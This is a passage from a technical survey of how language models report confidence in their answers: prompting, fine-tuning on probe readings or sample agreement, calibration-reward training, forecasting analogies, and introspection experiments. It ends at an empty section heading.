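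They then tested 20 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of factual questions. As a baseline, they used the model's ordinary answer, produced by always picking the most probable token. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Prompted summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
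| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |

Asking for a summary of the possible answers usually made the score worse, and reasoning first didn't help. A few small models improved by a point or two. When the researchers put 10 or 20 of the model's own samples into the prompt and asked for a summary of those, nearly every model beat its baseline. On one set of answers from Qwen2.5 72B, the model's summaries of its samples scored 88, slightly better than the 90 for summaries written by people (lower is better).

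The ordinary answer is a hard baseline to beat. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer in every sample on half of the questions, so its ordinary answer was already a perfect summary on those questions. Prompting for alternatives makes the summary worse on them. Kirchhof and colleagues found that this model listed several answers on 36% of all questions even though its samples agreed on one, and gave a single answer on only 7% even though its samples differed.

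The paper concludes that the summaries were nearly independent of the real spread, which is a little too strong. In the same figures, the model listed alternatives on 85% of the questions where its samples differed and on 67% of those where they agreed. The summaries therefore carry some information about the spread, but far too little for a reader to rely on.

Training didn't fix this. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries made from samples, to teach it to write them without seeing any samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones from the same collection. The model had apparently memorised summaries of particular spreads instead of learning to describe its own spread.

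Feeding samples back is therefore the only one of these methods that reliably made the reports more faithful. It needs no training, hidden states or marked answers, so it can be used on any subject. But it is slower, taking about 4.5 seconds per reply with 20 samples, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. The summaries also mentioned the right answer slightly more often, 76% of the time rather than 71%. This small gain in usefulness doesn't show that the percentages in the summaries were calibrated.

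### Prompts for probabilities and hedges

A stricter prompt asks for a probability for every candidate answer, with a total of 100%. This prevents the impossible totals that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they asked about each option separately. But a correct total doesn't make a report faithful, since "95%, 4% and 1%" and "60%, 24% and 16%" for the bridge both add up to 100%. In Dixon's study of market commentaries, such written probabilities identified the right category less often than category totals calculated from the same model's token probabilities.

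The prompt also works best when someone can supply the candidate answers. With open questions the model has to list them itself, and the SelfReflect results suggest that many will be answers it would rarely give. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that scoring every possible answer is generally impractical when there are very many, or when each requires a chain of thought.

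Liu and colleagues' MetaFaith prompts aim for hedging phrases instead of a list. A master prompt is combined with a description of one of three strategies to produce instructions, which the user's model receives before the question. The strategies are modelled on how people monitor their own thinking, and one includes sample phrases, each with a probability. In the bridge example, the ideal phrase would be one that readers take to mean about 60%.

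The method requires only a longer prompt and is meant to make the model's wording faithful to its own samples. Attaching probabilities to phrases addresses the problem Liu and Cohan found, in which the same phrase meant different levels of agreement on different datasets. But the model still needs a probability, such as 60%, before it can choose the matching phrase, and a list of phrases can't provide one.

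### Training on marked answers

Training can tie the written figure more directly to the question. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in a given answer. According to Damani and colleagues, the training labels were the model's measured accuracy. This is the third target in the table. Later methods have mostly changed the label or how the model learns it.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found with Gemma 3 4B that the choice of training questions can matter as much as the confidence label. He registered his method and success criteria before the main test. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he sampled ten replies, counted how many were right, and turned the count into a label from 5% to 95%. He then trained an adapter so that the model would write its most common answer followed by that label.

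The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. But the model got nearly all of those right in most samples, so nearly all the labels were high, and it learned to write 95% almost every time. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The experiment ended at that point under the registered rules.

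Cacioli then ran an unregistered version with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control version with the same labels shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so the model trained on unshuffled labels had learned something about the questions and not just a format. However, that model wrote either 5% or 95% in almost every reply. Its 5% answers were right 22% of the time and its 95% answers 77% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. An analyst could relabel them as 22% and 77%, but the reports would still have only two levels. One reason for the two levels is that 85% of the training questions had all ten samples right or all ten wrong.

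Somebody had to mark the samples as right or wrong, so Cacioli is only partly correct to describe the labels as coming from the model's own sampling distribution and not from an external source of correct answers. The marking also explains why the count of right answers in ten samples had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions. Knowing how many answers to a question were right is nearly enough to tell whether another answer to it is right, but nobody has that count for a new question. Cacioli's estimate that training lost about a quarter of the available information is therefore hard to interpret.

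For the bridge, this target would be around 60% if 1932 were right and around 25% if 1933 were. In either case, the rescued model would report 5% or 95%. Its reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than before, but they don't describe the spread, and the training lowered its trivia accuracy by 7.5 points. On a multiple-choice test unlike the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, while accuracy rose from 54% to 77% for unclear reasons. The shuffled control does little to explain the rise in accuracy, because only 66 of its 498 replies contained a readable answer.

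### Training on probe readings

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a correctness probe to produce the labels. They fitted a linear probe to the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. On TriviaQA, Qwen's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe. On three sets of factual questions that the probe had not been fitted to, its ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078, while that of stated confidence was between 0.436 and 0.661.

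A user who sees only text can't read a probe, so the researchers trained a model to write what the probe would have shown. They sampled 20 replies to each training question, each with reasoning and a stated confidence, and took a probe reading for each reply. They then replaced the confidence figures in the text with the probe reading. In one reply, the model said with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe reading was 66%, so they changed 85 to 66 and kept the wrong answer. Another model discarded replies whose wording no longer matched the new number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%.

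Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited replies. They called the method *self-distillation* because the training text comes from the model's own family. In the bridge example, a reply of "1932, 95%" would become "1932, 45%". A variant uses the average probe reading over all 20 replies to a question.

Because they repeated the procedure with other labels, the study also compares three of the targets in the first table directly. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

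| Source of the stated figure | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on the three other sets | AUROC on the three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, with a conversion table fitted on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on agreement among its samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Trained on the share of its samples that are right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
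| Trained on probe readings | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on average probe readings | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The second row makes the comparison missing from the news-forecasting study. On familiar questions, converting the stated figures worked as well as any training. On new questions, the conversion table did much worse than the probe-trained models because it was fitted to the model's overconfidence on TriviaQA, and the model was far more overconfident elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the replies with their original figures left the ECE on the other sets at 0.522, so the improvement came from the new labels.

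The third row matters most for the answer spread. Its labels required no marked answers. The researchers grouped the sampled answers and had the model state how often its answer came up, which would be 60% for the bridge. Training on these labels more than halved the ECE on unfamiliar questions. The fall was steeper for Ministral, from 0.634 to 0.169. So a model can learn to state, in a single run, something close to its answer shares, at least for short factual answers. By contrast, training Qwen3 8B to write summaries failed, perhaps because a list of alternatives is much harder to learn than one number.

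Xi and colleagues sampled the training replies at a temperature of 1.5 but tested the models at 0.6, so the labels describe a wider spread than a user would get by asking the finished model again. The higher sampling temperature may have helped calibration by lowering the labels, but it makes the reports less faithful to the spread at the temperature in use.

Surprisingly, probe readings worked better than the share of right samples, even though the share was the more accurate label. To find out why, the researchers swapped parts of the two labels. When they kept the probe's ranking of the training replies but used the share's values, the ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.145. When they used the share's ranking with the probe's values, it was 0.233. The ranking therefore accounted for most of the advantage. Their explanation is that a probe's ranking depends only on information in the hidden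 state, so another model from the same family can learn to reproduce it. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise those cases.

Agreement among samples fails differently, by underestimating accuracy on some questions. On 13% of questions, the average probe reading was far above the share of samples that gave the same answer, and on those questions that share was 38 percentage points below the actual accuracy. The model trained on agreement had learned to repeat this underestimate, so its reports were faithful but less accurate.

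The probe-trained models have clear limits:

- When a model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe reading and the stated figures all stayed high, between 65% and 89%. Training on the probe can't remove confident misconceptions that the probe itself misses.
- The probe mostly identified which questions the model could answer. Among answers to one question, it ranked right above wrong with an AUROC of only 0.65, so a figure of 45% for 1932 would say more about the bridge question than about that year.
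- On a set of maths problems, the probe's ranking carried over but its probabilities didn't.

Another method, *ConfTuner*, trains only the final confidence figure, using a version of the Brier score. In the same tests, it ranked unfamiliar answers better than self-distillation (AUROC 0.815) and had a slightly better Brier score, but its ECE was slightly higher (0.125). Among replies that also mentioned a confidence figure during the reasoning, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28% of ConfTuner's replies, compared with 0.1% for self-distillation, which had edited both figures together.

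Self-distillation adds no computation to a reply, but preparing it requires access to hidden states, thousands of marked answers and a new probe for each model. There is strong evidence that it makes reports more accurate on factual questions, though it is harder to establish whether it makes them more faithful. Xi and colleagues found that each trained model's figures stayed closest to the label it had learned from. But those labels came from the original model's hidden states, and the trained model has different weights. Researchers would have to compare the trained model's figures with its own hidden states or samples to show that they are faithful.

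### Other internal targets

*From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the share of correct samples doesn't reflect what the wrong samples look like. Suppose 1932 is correct and gets 30 of 50 replies. The other 20 might all be 1933, or 20 different years. The paper's confidence target, CogConf, separates such cases by also taking into account how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declined to answer. Its training method, CogAlign, then teaches the model to state the resulting confidence. The paper reports better calibration on six sets of factual questions, including unfamiliar ones, without a loss of question-answering ability.

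CogConf needs both repeated samples and marked answers to build its labels. These labels may reflect the spread more faithfully than a simple share does, since they depend on more of the spread. But if two questions with the same accuracy get different labels, at least one label must differ from that accuracy, so the figure isn't necessarily the chance of being right.

A probe reading can also be useful before the model starts to answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* describes how to predict the later, better reading from the earlier hidden state. The researcher fits one probe after the model has answered, using marked answers. A second predictor then reads the hidden state from before the answer and learns to match the first probe's output by minimising

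$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

where t_i is the later probe's reading for question i and ĉ_i is the early prediction. For the bridge, the early predictor would aim for 45%. If it learned from the mark alone, its label would be 0% or 100%, and a lucky guess would count as much as reliable knowledge.

In tests on five open-weight models, the early predictors achieved much of the calibration improvement that comes from waiting for the answer. They also worked on new datasets within the same broad domain, such as mathematics. Because they don't require generating an answer, they are useful for software that must decide whether to look something up first. The method makes the confidence figure shown beside a reply more accurate, but it doesn't change the language model, so the model's own written confidence is no more faithful than before.

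### Rewarding good probabilities

Reinforcement learning can train the stated figure without any labels for it. Damani and colleagues have the model reason, answer, discuss its uncertainty and write a confidence q. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), gives each reply the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

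$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If answers like 1932 are right 45% of the time, the average reward is −0.05 for stating 95%, 0.18 for stating 60%, and 0.20 for stating 45%.

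Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it wouldn't work in place of the Brier penalty. A model that honestly reports 45% confidence would get an average combined reward of about −0.24, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

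The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE, same kind of question | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
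|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, RLCR removed nearly all the miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets, it halved the calibration error compared with ordinary training, but the error still averaged 21 percentage points, which is large. The discussion of uncertainty contributed less than the reward did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to leave out the discussion, its ECE was 0.09 on familiar questions and 0.26 on the others. When they had the correctness-only model write such a discussion, its ECE on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

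Damani and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the last layer, and it did badly on the other datasets, with an ECE of 0.38. The probes of Xi and colleagues worked well on unfamiliar questions, but the best results came from about 60–65% of the way through the model, and results on unfamiliar questions were worse nearer the end. The choice of layer is therefore a likely cause of the difference, though the two studies also used different models and questions.

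RLCR trains confidence reports against whether the answer was marked correct, which makes them more accurate. Some evidence suggests they also become more consistent with one another. When a model gave different answers to the same familiar question, its confidence figures for those answers added up to roughly 100%, though the totals were too high on other datasets. In the bridge example, consistent reports could not give 95% for 1932 in one run and 95% for 1933 in the next. They would not have to match the 60–24 split, however, since 45% and 40% would also be consistent. The training requires marked answers, and each reply is longer, at about 249 tokens compared with 92.

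### Separating the confidence from the reasoning

RLCR applies one reward to the entire reply, including the reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that this slows learning in an overconfident model. Right replies usually carry somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more frequent also raises average confidence. A calibration reward pushes average confidence down, which makes the same confident, right replies less frequent. This argument is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues because the proof establishes which reply earns the highest reward, while the conflict concerns the steps a model takes to learn that reply.

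Their method, *decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO), splits each reply at a marker between the answer and the confidence figure. The tokens before the marker earn a reward only for correctness. The tokens after it earn a reward only for being close to a target c*:

$$c^* = \lambda \times \text{share of the group's replies that are right} + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

The group consists of eight replies to the same question. This kind of training generates them anyway, so calculating the share of correct replies requires no extra sampling. That share is a steadier label than the mark for a single reply, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the bridge opened in 1932 and the model gives that answer 60% of the time. With λ at one half, the target would be about 80% for a reply of 1932 and about 30% for a reply of 1933.

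Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and averaged the results over five sets of test problems. DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR had 56.5% and 0.139, so they differed mainly in accuracy. Some of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from the request for a confidence figure. A model trained only for correctness scored 60.4% normally but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, less than a point above RLCR. The best evidence for the separation is that removing it from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258.

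The reward for the confidence tokens is theoretically flawed because it uses the absolute gap between the figure and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example above, a model that couldn't tell its right replies from its wrong ones would lose least by always writing 80%, the target for most of its replies. Only 60% of those replies are right. The researchers' proof that the stated figure settles at the model's accuracy assumes a proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. In practice the damage seems limited, since even a version trained only on individual marks, where this problem should be worst, had an ECE of 0.138.

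Like RLCR, DCPO aims at accuracy, but the evidence for it comes from narrower tests. Ma and colleagues tested the maths-trained model on maths and a code-trained model on code, so it is unclear how well either would state its confidence on a very different subject, such as the history of a bridge.

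## When a confidence report is honest

Training on marked answers can make a model's confidence figures more accurate, and showing a model its own samples can make its reports more faithful. Weather forecasters have long separated these two goals. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is how well it matches the forecaster's own judgment. *Quality* is how well it matches the weather, which reliability diagrams and Brier scores measure. *Value* is how much it helps people who use it to make decisions.

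A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 5% but announces 20%, perhaps because people complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine, is *shading* the forecast. The forecast lacks consistency, whatever the weather turns out to be. A sincere forecaster with poor judgment gives consistent but poor forecasts. Murphy also criticized forecasters who leave out uncertainty altogether, calling this "an extreme form of inconsistency" in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. By that standard, a model that answers "1932" to the bridge question without qualification is inconsistent if 40% of its samples disagree.

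Shading is hard to prove from a forecaster's record. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of the channel's rain forecasts with observations at 42 US locations. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But of the 4,930 times the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

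Bickel and Kim attribute this apparent shading to the way the channel's software adjusted the forecasts. The forecasters did not edit the probabilities directly. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software then made the smallest change to the numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software apparently treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. The forecasts for eight days ahead, which people rarely edited, were also odd, giving 60% on 4,082 occasions and 50% on only 95. Those figures did not come from a forecaster's judgment, so there was nothing to shade. A language model's habit of writing 95% is equally weak evidence of insincerity.

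A record of forecasts and outcomes can establish quality but not consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996) analysed such a record in detail and wrote that they could not say anything about consistency. Researchers who study language models are better able to assess it because they can record and alter a model's internal states, but they have difficulty deciding which state, if any, is equivalent to the forecaster's judgment.

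### What a spread is about

An answer spread predicts the model's own replies. To treat a 60% share for 1932 as confidence about the bridge, we have to assume that the question has one right answer, that the sampling settings don't distort the shares, and that 1932 has a large share because of evidence about the bridge and not just because people often write it.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the assumption that a model's confidence shows up in how often it gives each answer when sampled. The user chooses the temperature and can restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. A strict enough restriction would make nearly any model answer the same way every time. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is a temperature of 1 with no restriction, since this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. Even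 with these settings, they could find no account of why confidence should show up in the frequencies.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives a reason to read the share a base model gives its top answer as the chance that the answer is right. That reason doesn't extend to most post-trained models. It also concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that a model holds an opinion about any particular question.

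The spread also mixes variation caused by missing knowledge with variation among correct answers. The split between 1932 and 1933 is the first kind, because the bridge opened in only one year. But if a model is asked to name a river in France, it might say "the Loire" 60% of the time and "the Seine" 40% of the time, and be right every time. If it then reported "I'm 60% sure that the Loire is in France", the percentage would match the spread but misrepresent what the model knows. The model should look up the date of the bridge, but it has no such reason to look up the rivers.

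Asking "Is the Loire a river in France?" avoids this problem but creates another. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the statement, so an analyst can add up their probabilities. But suppose the model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably". Keeling and Street point out that there is no obvious way to combine these into one degree of confidence, because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence.

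### The case for reliability alone

Someone deciding whether to check the date of the bridge needs to know the chance that 1932 is wrong. If answers given with 45% confidence are right 45% of the time, the rule for weighing the effort of checking against the harm of an error works, whether the figure came from the model, a probe or a clerk with a table. People already plan their weekends using weather ensembles, which are sets of simulations that have no beliefs. On this view, only Murphy's quality and value matter, and insisting on consistency could do harm, because a model that faithfully reported an overconfident spread would pass the overconfidence on to its users.

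Researchers who work on honesty usually want confidence reports to be more than reliable. Keeling and Street quote Lin, Hilton and Evans, who warned in 2022 that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". A defender of reliability can reply that imitation does no harm as long as the reported confidence levels stay reliable.

A model's track record covers only the kinds of question on which somebody has checked its answers, and it may not hold for others. For example, the conversion table that Xi and colleagues fitted to one trivia collection did much worse on others. A reader facing an unfamiliar kind of question therefore needs another reason to trust the confidence figure, and knowing how the model produces it could provide one. This is a good argument for caring about where a figure comes from, but only as a guide to its reliability, so it doesn't show that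 honesty requires anything beyond reliability.

### Reports that depend on the state they describe

If a model writes "60%" after every question, whatever its spread, it seems wrong to call its report on the bridge honest, even if the number happens to match its spread there. The argument for a further requirement is that an honest report must also depend on the state it describes. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly discussed this dependence as introspection, and they disagree about how direct it must be.

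Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lenient definition of introspection. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done, and they attributed the whole account to imitation of human writers. In a second case, Gemini was told that it had a temperature setting and correctly inferred from its recent text that the setting was low. This report met the definition because it was accurate and was based on text that the setting had shaped.

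*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this standard is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then says he has a fever, his report is accurate and the fever caused it, but he hasn't introspected. The paper would require *privileged access*, meaning that the process that produces the report must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

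They also repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. A model that had just written a sentence was no better at guessing its own temperature than a different model that read the same sentence, and neither did better than chance.

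The dispute affects how to judge the most faithful prompting method in the previous section, in which Kirchhof and colleagues gave a model 20 of its own samples and had it summarise them. The summary depends on the spread through the samples, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second because another model could read the same samples and write the same summary. Still, the man with the thermometer is honest when he says he has a fever. Privileged access would make a confidence report more informative and reduce the runs needed from 21 to one, but honesty does not seem to require it.

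Anthropic proposed a stricter set of tests in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the later version of that work, sets four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the report depends causally on the state, so changing the state would change the report.
- **Internality:** that influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
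- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers a fact about its own state before reporting it, instead of translating the state straight into words.

The last condition is meant to exclude cases where an internal impulse to say "love" simply makes the model write "love". The experiments use *concept injection*, in which researchers add a vector representing a concept to the model's hidden states and test whether the model reports it. The prompt stays the same, so a correct report can't come from reading it. Models were able to report the concept accurately, but they did not do so consistently.

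Later studies differ on what the models detect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four conditions and concludes that, before answering, models process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues for a more limited ability: a model can detect that something is unusual, but this detection doesn't depend on what the unusual thing is. The difference is important for confidence reports because a model can't distinguish 60% confidence from 80% using only a general sense that something is unusual.

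A model's stated confidence can respond to a change that the model fails to report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compared real interventions on eight models' hidden states with sham ones. In one model, average stated confidence was 0.62 after a real intervention and 0.86 after a sham, although the two groups overlapped considerably (AUROC 0.65). Its answers about whether anything had changed were exactly at chance. The intervention lowered the model's average stated confidence, but the model showed no sign of representing that an intervention had occurred.

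### The case against any belief to report

Sincerity normally means saying what one believes, so a speaker without beliefs can't be sincere or insincere. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute degrees of belief to models. They find it plausible that models have degrees of belief but think the evidence is inconclusive, and they doubt that current methods would measure them properly. They give no weight to a model's own statements that it is confident, because a model trained on human writing would produce such statements anyway.

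The answer spread is an especially poor candidate for a belief. A user can raise the share for 1932 just by lowering the temperature, and it would be strange if that also changed the model's opinion about the bridge. Probes provide only limited evidence of belief. Keeling and Street note that a probe could predict whether statements are true by detecting something other than belief, such as a desire that happened to correlate with truth.

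Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a way to make progress. They reject the common argument that a system built to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth because doing so is useful. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for treating an internal representation as belief-like:

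| Standard | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer | Probes often meet this on questions like those used to fit them |
| Coherence | It fits together logically and survives rephrasing | In their earlier work, adding negated sentences cut one probe's accuracy from over 80% to 40–60% |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Correctness probes transfer between similar tasks but not to all tasks |
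| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Altering confidence signals changes how often models decline to answer |

The entry on use comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In that study, boosting a model's internal confidence signals made it abstain less often, and suppressing them made it abstain more. The study also found that token probabilities and stated confidence each lose some of the information in a richer internal representation. These results are probably the best evidence that models have something like a degree of confidence, but they also suggest that the answer spread captures only part of it.

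The shares in an answer spread always add up to 100% because an analyst calculates them that way, so this coherence is not evidence of belief. A model's stated confidences are not guaranteed to add up, so the impossible totals that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found are evidence against treating them as beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why a familiar way to encourage honesty doesn't work for models. Paying people according to the Brier score rewards them for reporting their confidence honestly, but a model can't spend money, so payment may give it no incentive. Developers can use the score as a training reward instead, but training changes the model until its reports score well. The trained model may give better reports, but they aren't evidence of what it believed before training.

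A model can make a true or false statement about itself even if it has no belief about the answer. "If you asked me again, I would say 1932 about 60% of the time" is a prediction about its behaviour, and anyone can check it by asking repeatedly. Yona and colleagues proposed a similar reading of "I am confident" in 2026.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a developer's software looks up the model's "95%" in a table of past results and shows the user "45%". This will satisfy anyone who cares only about reliability. Someone who wants the report to come from the model will object that the model still reported 95% and that the 45% is the developer's figure. That figure is honest if the screen presents it as the developer's, for example as "Answers like this are right 45% of the time." If the software edits the model's own sentence to read "I'm 45% sure", the user gets a better number but a false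 account of where it came from. The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts also came from software changing a number, but in that case the change made the number worse.

Suppose a model reports an overconfident spread exactly. On the science questions in Ding's data, GPT-4.1 would then report 89% confidence in answers that were right 48% of the time. If it did so because of the spread, it would meet Murphy's standard of consistency, but it would mislead users by overstating its accuracy by 41 percentage points. The wording is at fault, because the model could truthfully say "I would give this answer about nine times in ten" but not "This answer has an 89% chance of being right." A developer who knew about the overconfidence and chose the second wording would be deceiving users, even if we decided that the model was not.

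The third case is the closest to what training produces. A model is trained on thousands of marked answers and learns that it is right about 45% of the time on obscure bridges, so it writes "45%" whenever a question mentions one. It would write this even if its sampled answers agreed almost perfectly for one bridge and scattered across 20 years for another. The figures could be well calibrated, but they would depend on the topic and not on the model's state.

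*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes *model confidence*, which belongs to one model and its response, from *item difficulty*, which is how hard a problem is for a whole population of solvers. Models' confidence reports seem to carry a lot of information about item difficulty. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) cites an argument by Moran and Whiting that confidence in individual questions is largely a signal of general difficulty. The paper's own data suggest that confidence may carry a little more information than that. Among subjects of similar fame, a small correlation of 0.134 remained, although the confidence scale was too coarse to measure it well.

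*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found a stronger link between confidence and correctness in medical cases. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.876, and it was still related to correctness after an adjustment for difficulty. This makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole link, though the adjustment can only remove the kind of difficulty that the researchers measured. The model lowered its confidence by about five points when information was missing, but not significantly when the information conflicted.

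Reporting a topic's difficulty can be honest. A person who says "I usually get these wrong" may know it only from old exam results. But such a report misleads readers who take it as a judgment about this particular answer, as most people would take "I'm 45% sure".

### Altering the signal to see whether the report follows

A causal test can distinguish a model that bases its confidence reports on the question's topic from one that bases them on its own internal state. The researcher keeps the question and answer the same, changes the internal signal, and checks whether the report changes to match. The test needs a control, because any disturbance to a hidden state might alter the report.

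*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports this test on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with the one from a different question. Replacing a high-confidence question's state with a low-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts went beyond the general disruption caused by control swaps between questions with the same confidence. Swapping the state one token later had no such effect.

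The line break comes before the request, and a model can't look ahead, so it must have encoded something about its confidence before the request appeared. Other self-reports may not work this way. *Don't Ask* (2026) contrasts confidence reports with ratings of emotional states, and found that asking for such a rating displaces the state being rated.

Stated confidence therefore depends causally on an internal state, but that state may not be the answer spread. The researchers also altered the hidden state just before the answer, from which the model generates the answer's first word, and the rating did not change. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. The model seems to assess the answer after generating it, largely independently of the probabilities that produced it. In the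 bridge example, "95%" could be a grounded report of how well "1932" seems to fit the question, yet barely reflect the 24% share for 1933.

That conclusion needs qualifying because the state before the answer determines only the first token's probabilities, and the spread may depend on later tokens. The researchers also chose their donor questions by stated confidence and did not measure how the swap affected the answers the model would give if sampled again.

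*The Value Axis* (2026) controls for the possibility that steering might just make a model more agreeable. The researchers took 400 unfinished attempts at competition maths problems and asked Qwen3 whether each would probably reach the right answer. Steering along a direction for being on the right track produced more "yes" replies to this question and fewer when the researchers inverted it, a pattern that agreeableness alone would not produce. Miao and Ungar also moved stated confidence up and down by steering. But in all this work, the altered signal is an internal sense of success or confidence, not the spread over possible answers.

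To test directly whether stated confidence depends on the spread, a researcher could start with pairs of questions for which the model states the same confidence but its most common answer makes up different shares of its sampled answers, such as 60% and 95%. The researcher would swap the hidden states between the two questions, resample the answers to confirm that the spread had changed, and check whether the stated confidence changed with it. A model that bases its stated confidence on the topic would fail this test if both questions were about obscure bridges, because its stated confidence would stay the same.

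Researchers may also be able to look for a shared cause without checking each report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included descriptions.

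They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, one in each pair on the early version and the other on the late version, and estimated which parts of each adapter mattered for choosing and which for describing. The overlap between the two averaged 0.34 for the models with faithful descriptions and 0.08 for the others. The researchers had instilled these preferences artificially, so the method may not transfer to confidence. Researchers could try it by comparing the components that shape a model's answer spread with those that shape its stated confidence.

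### What developers ask of their models

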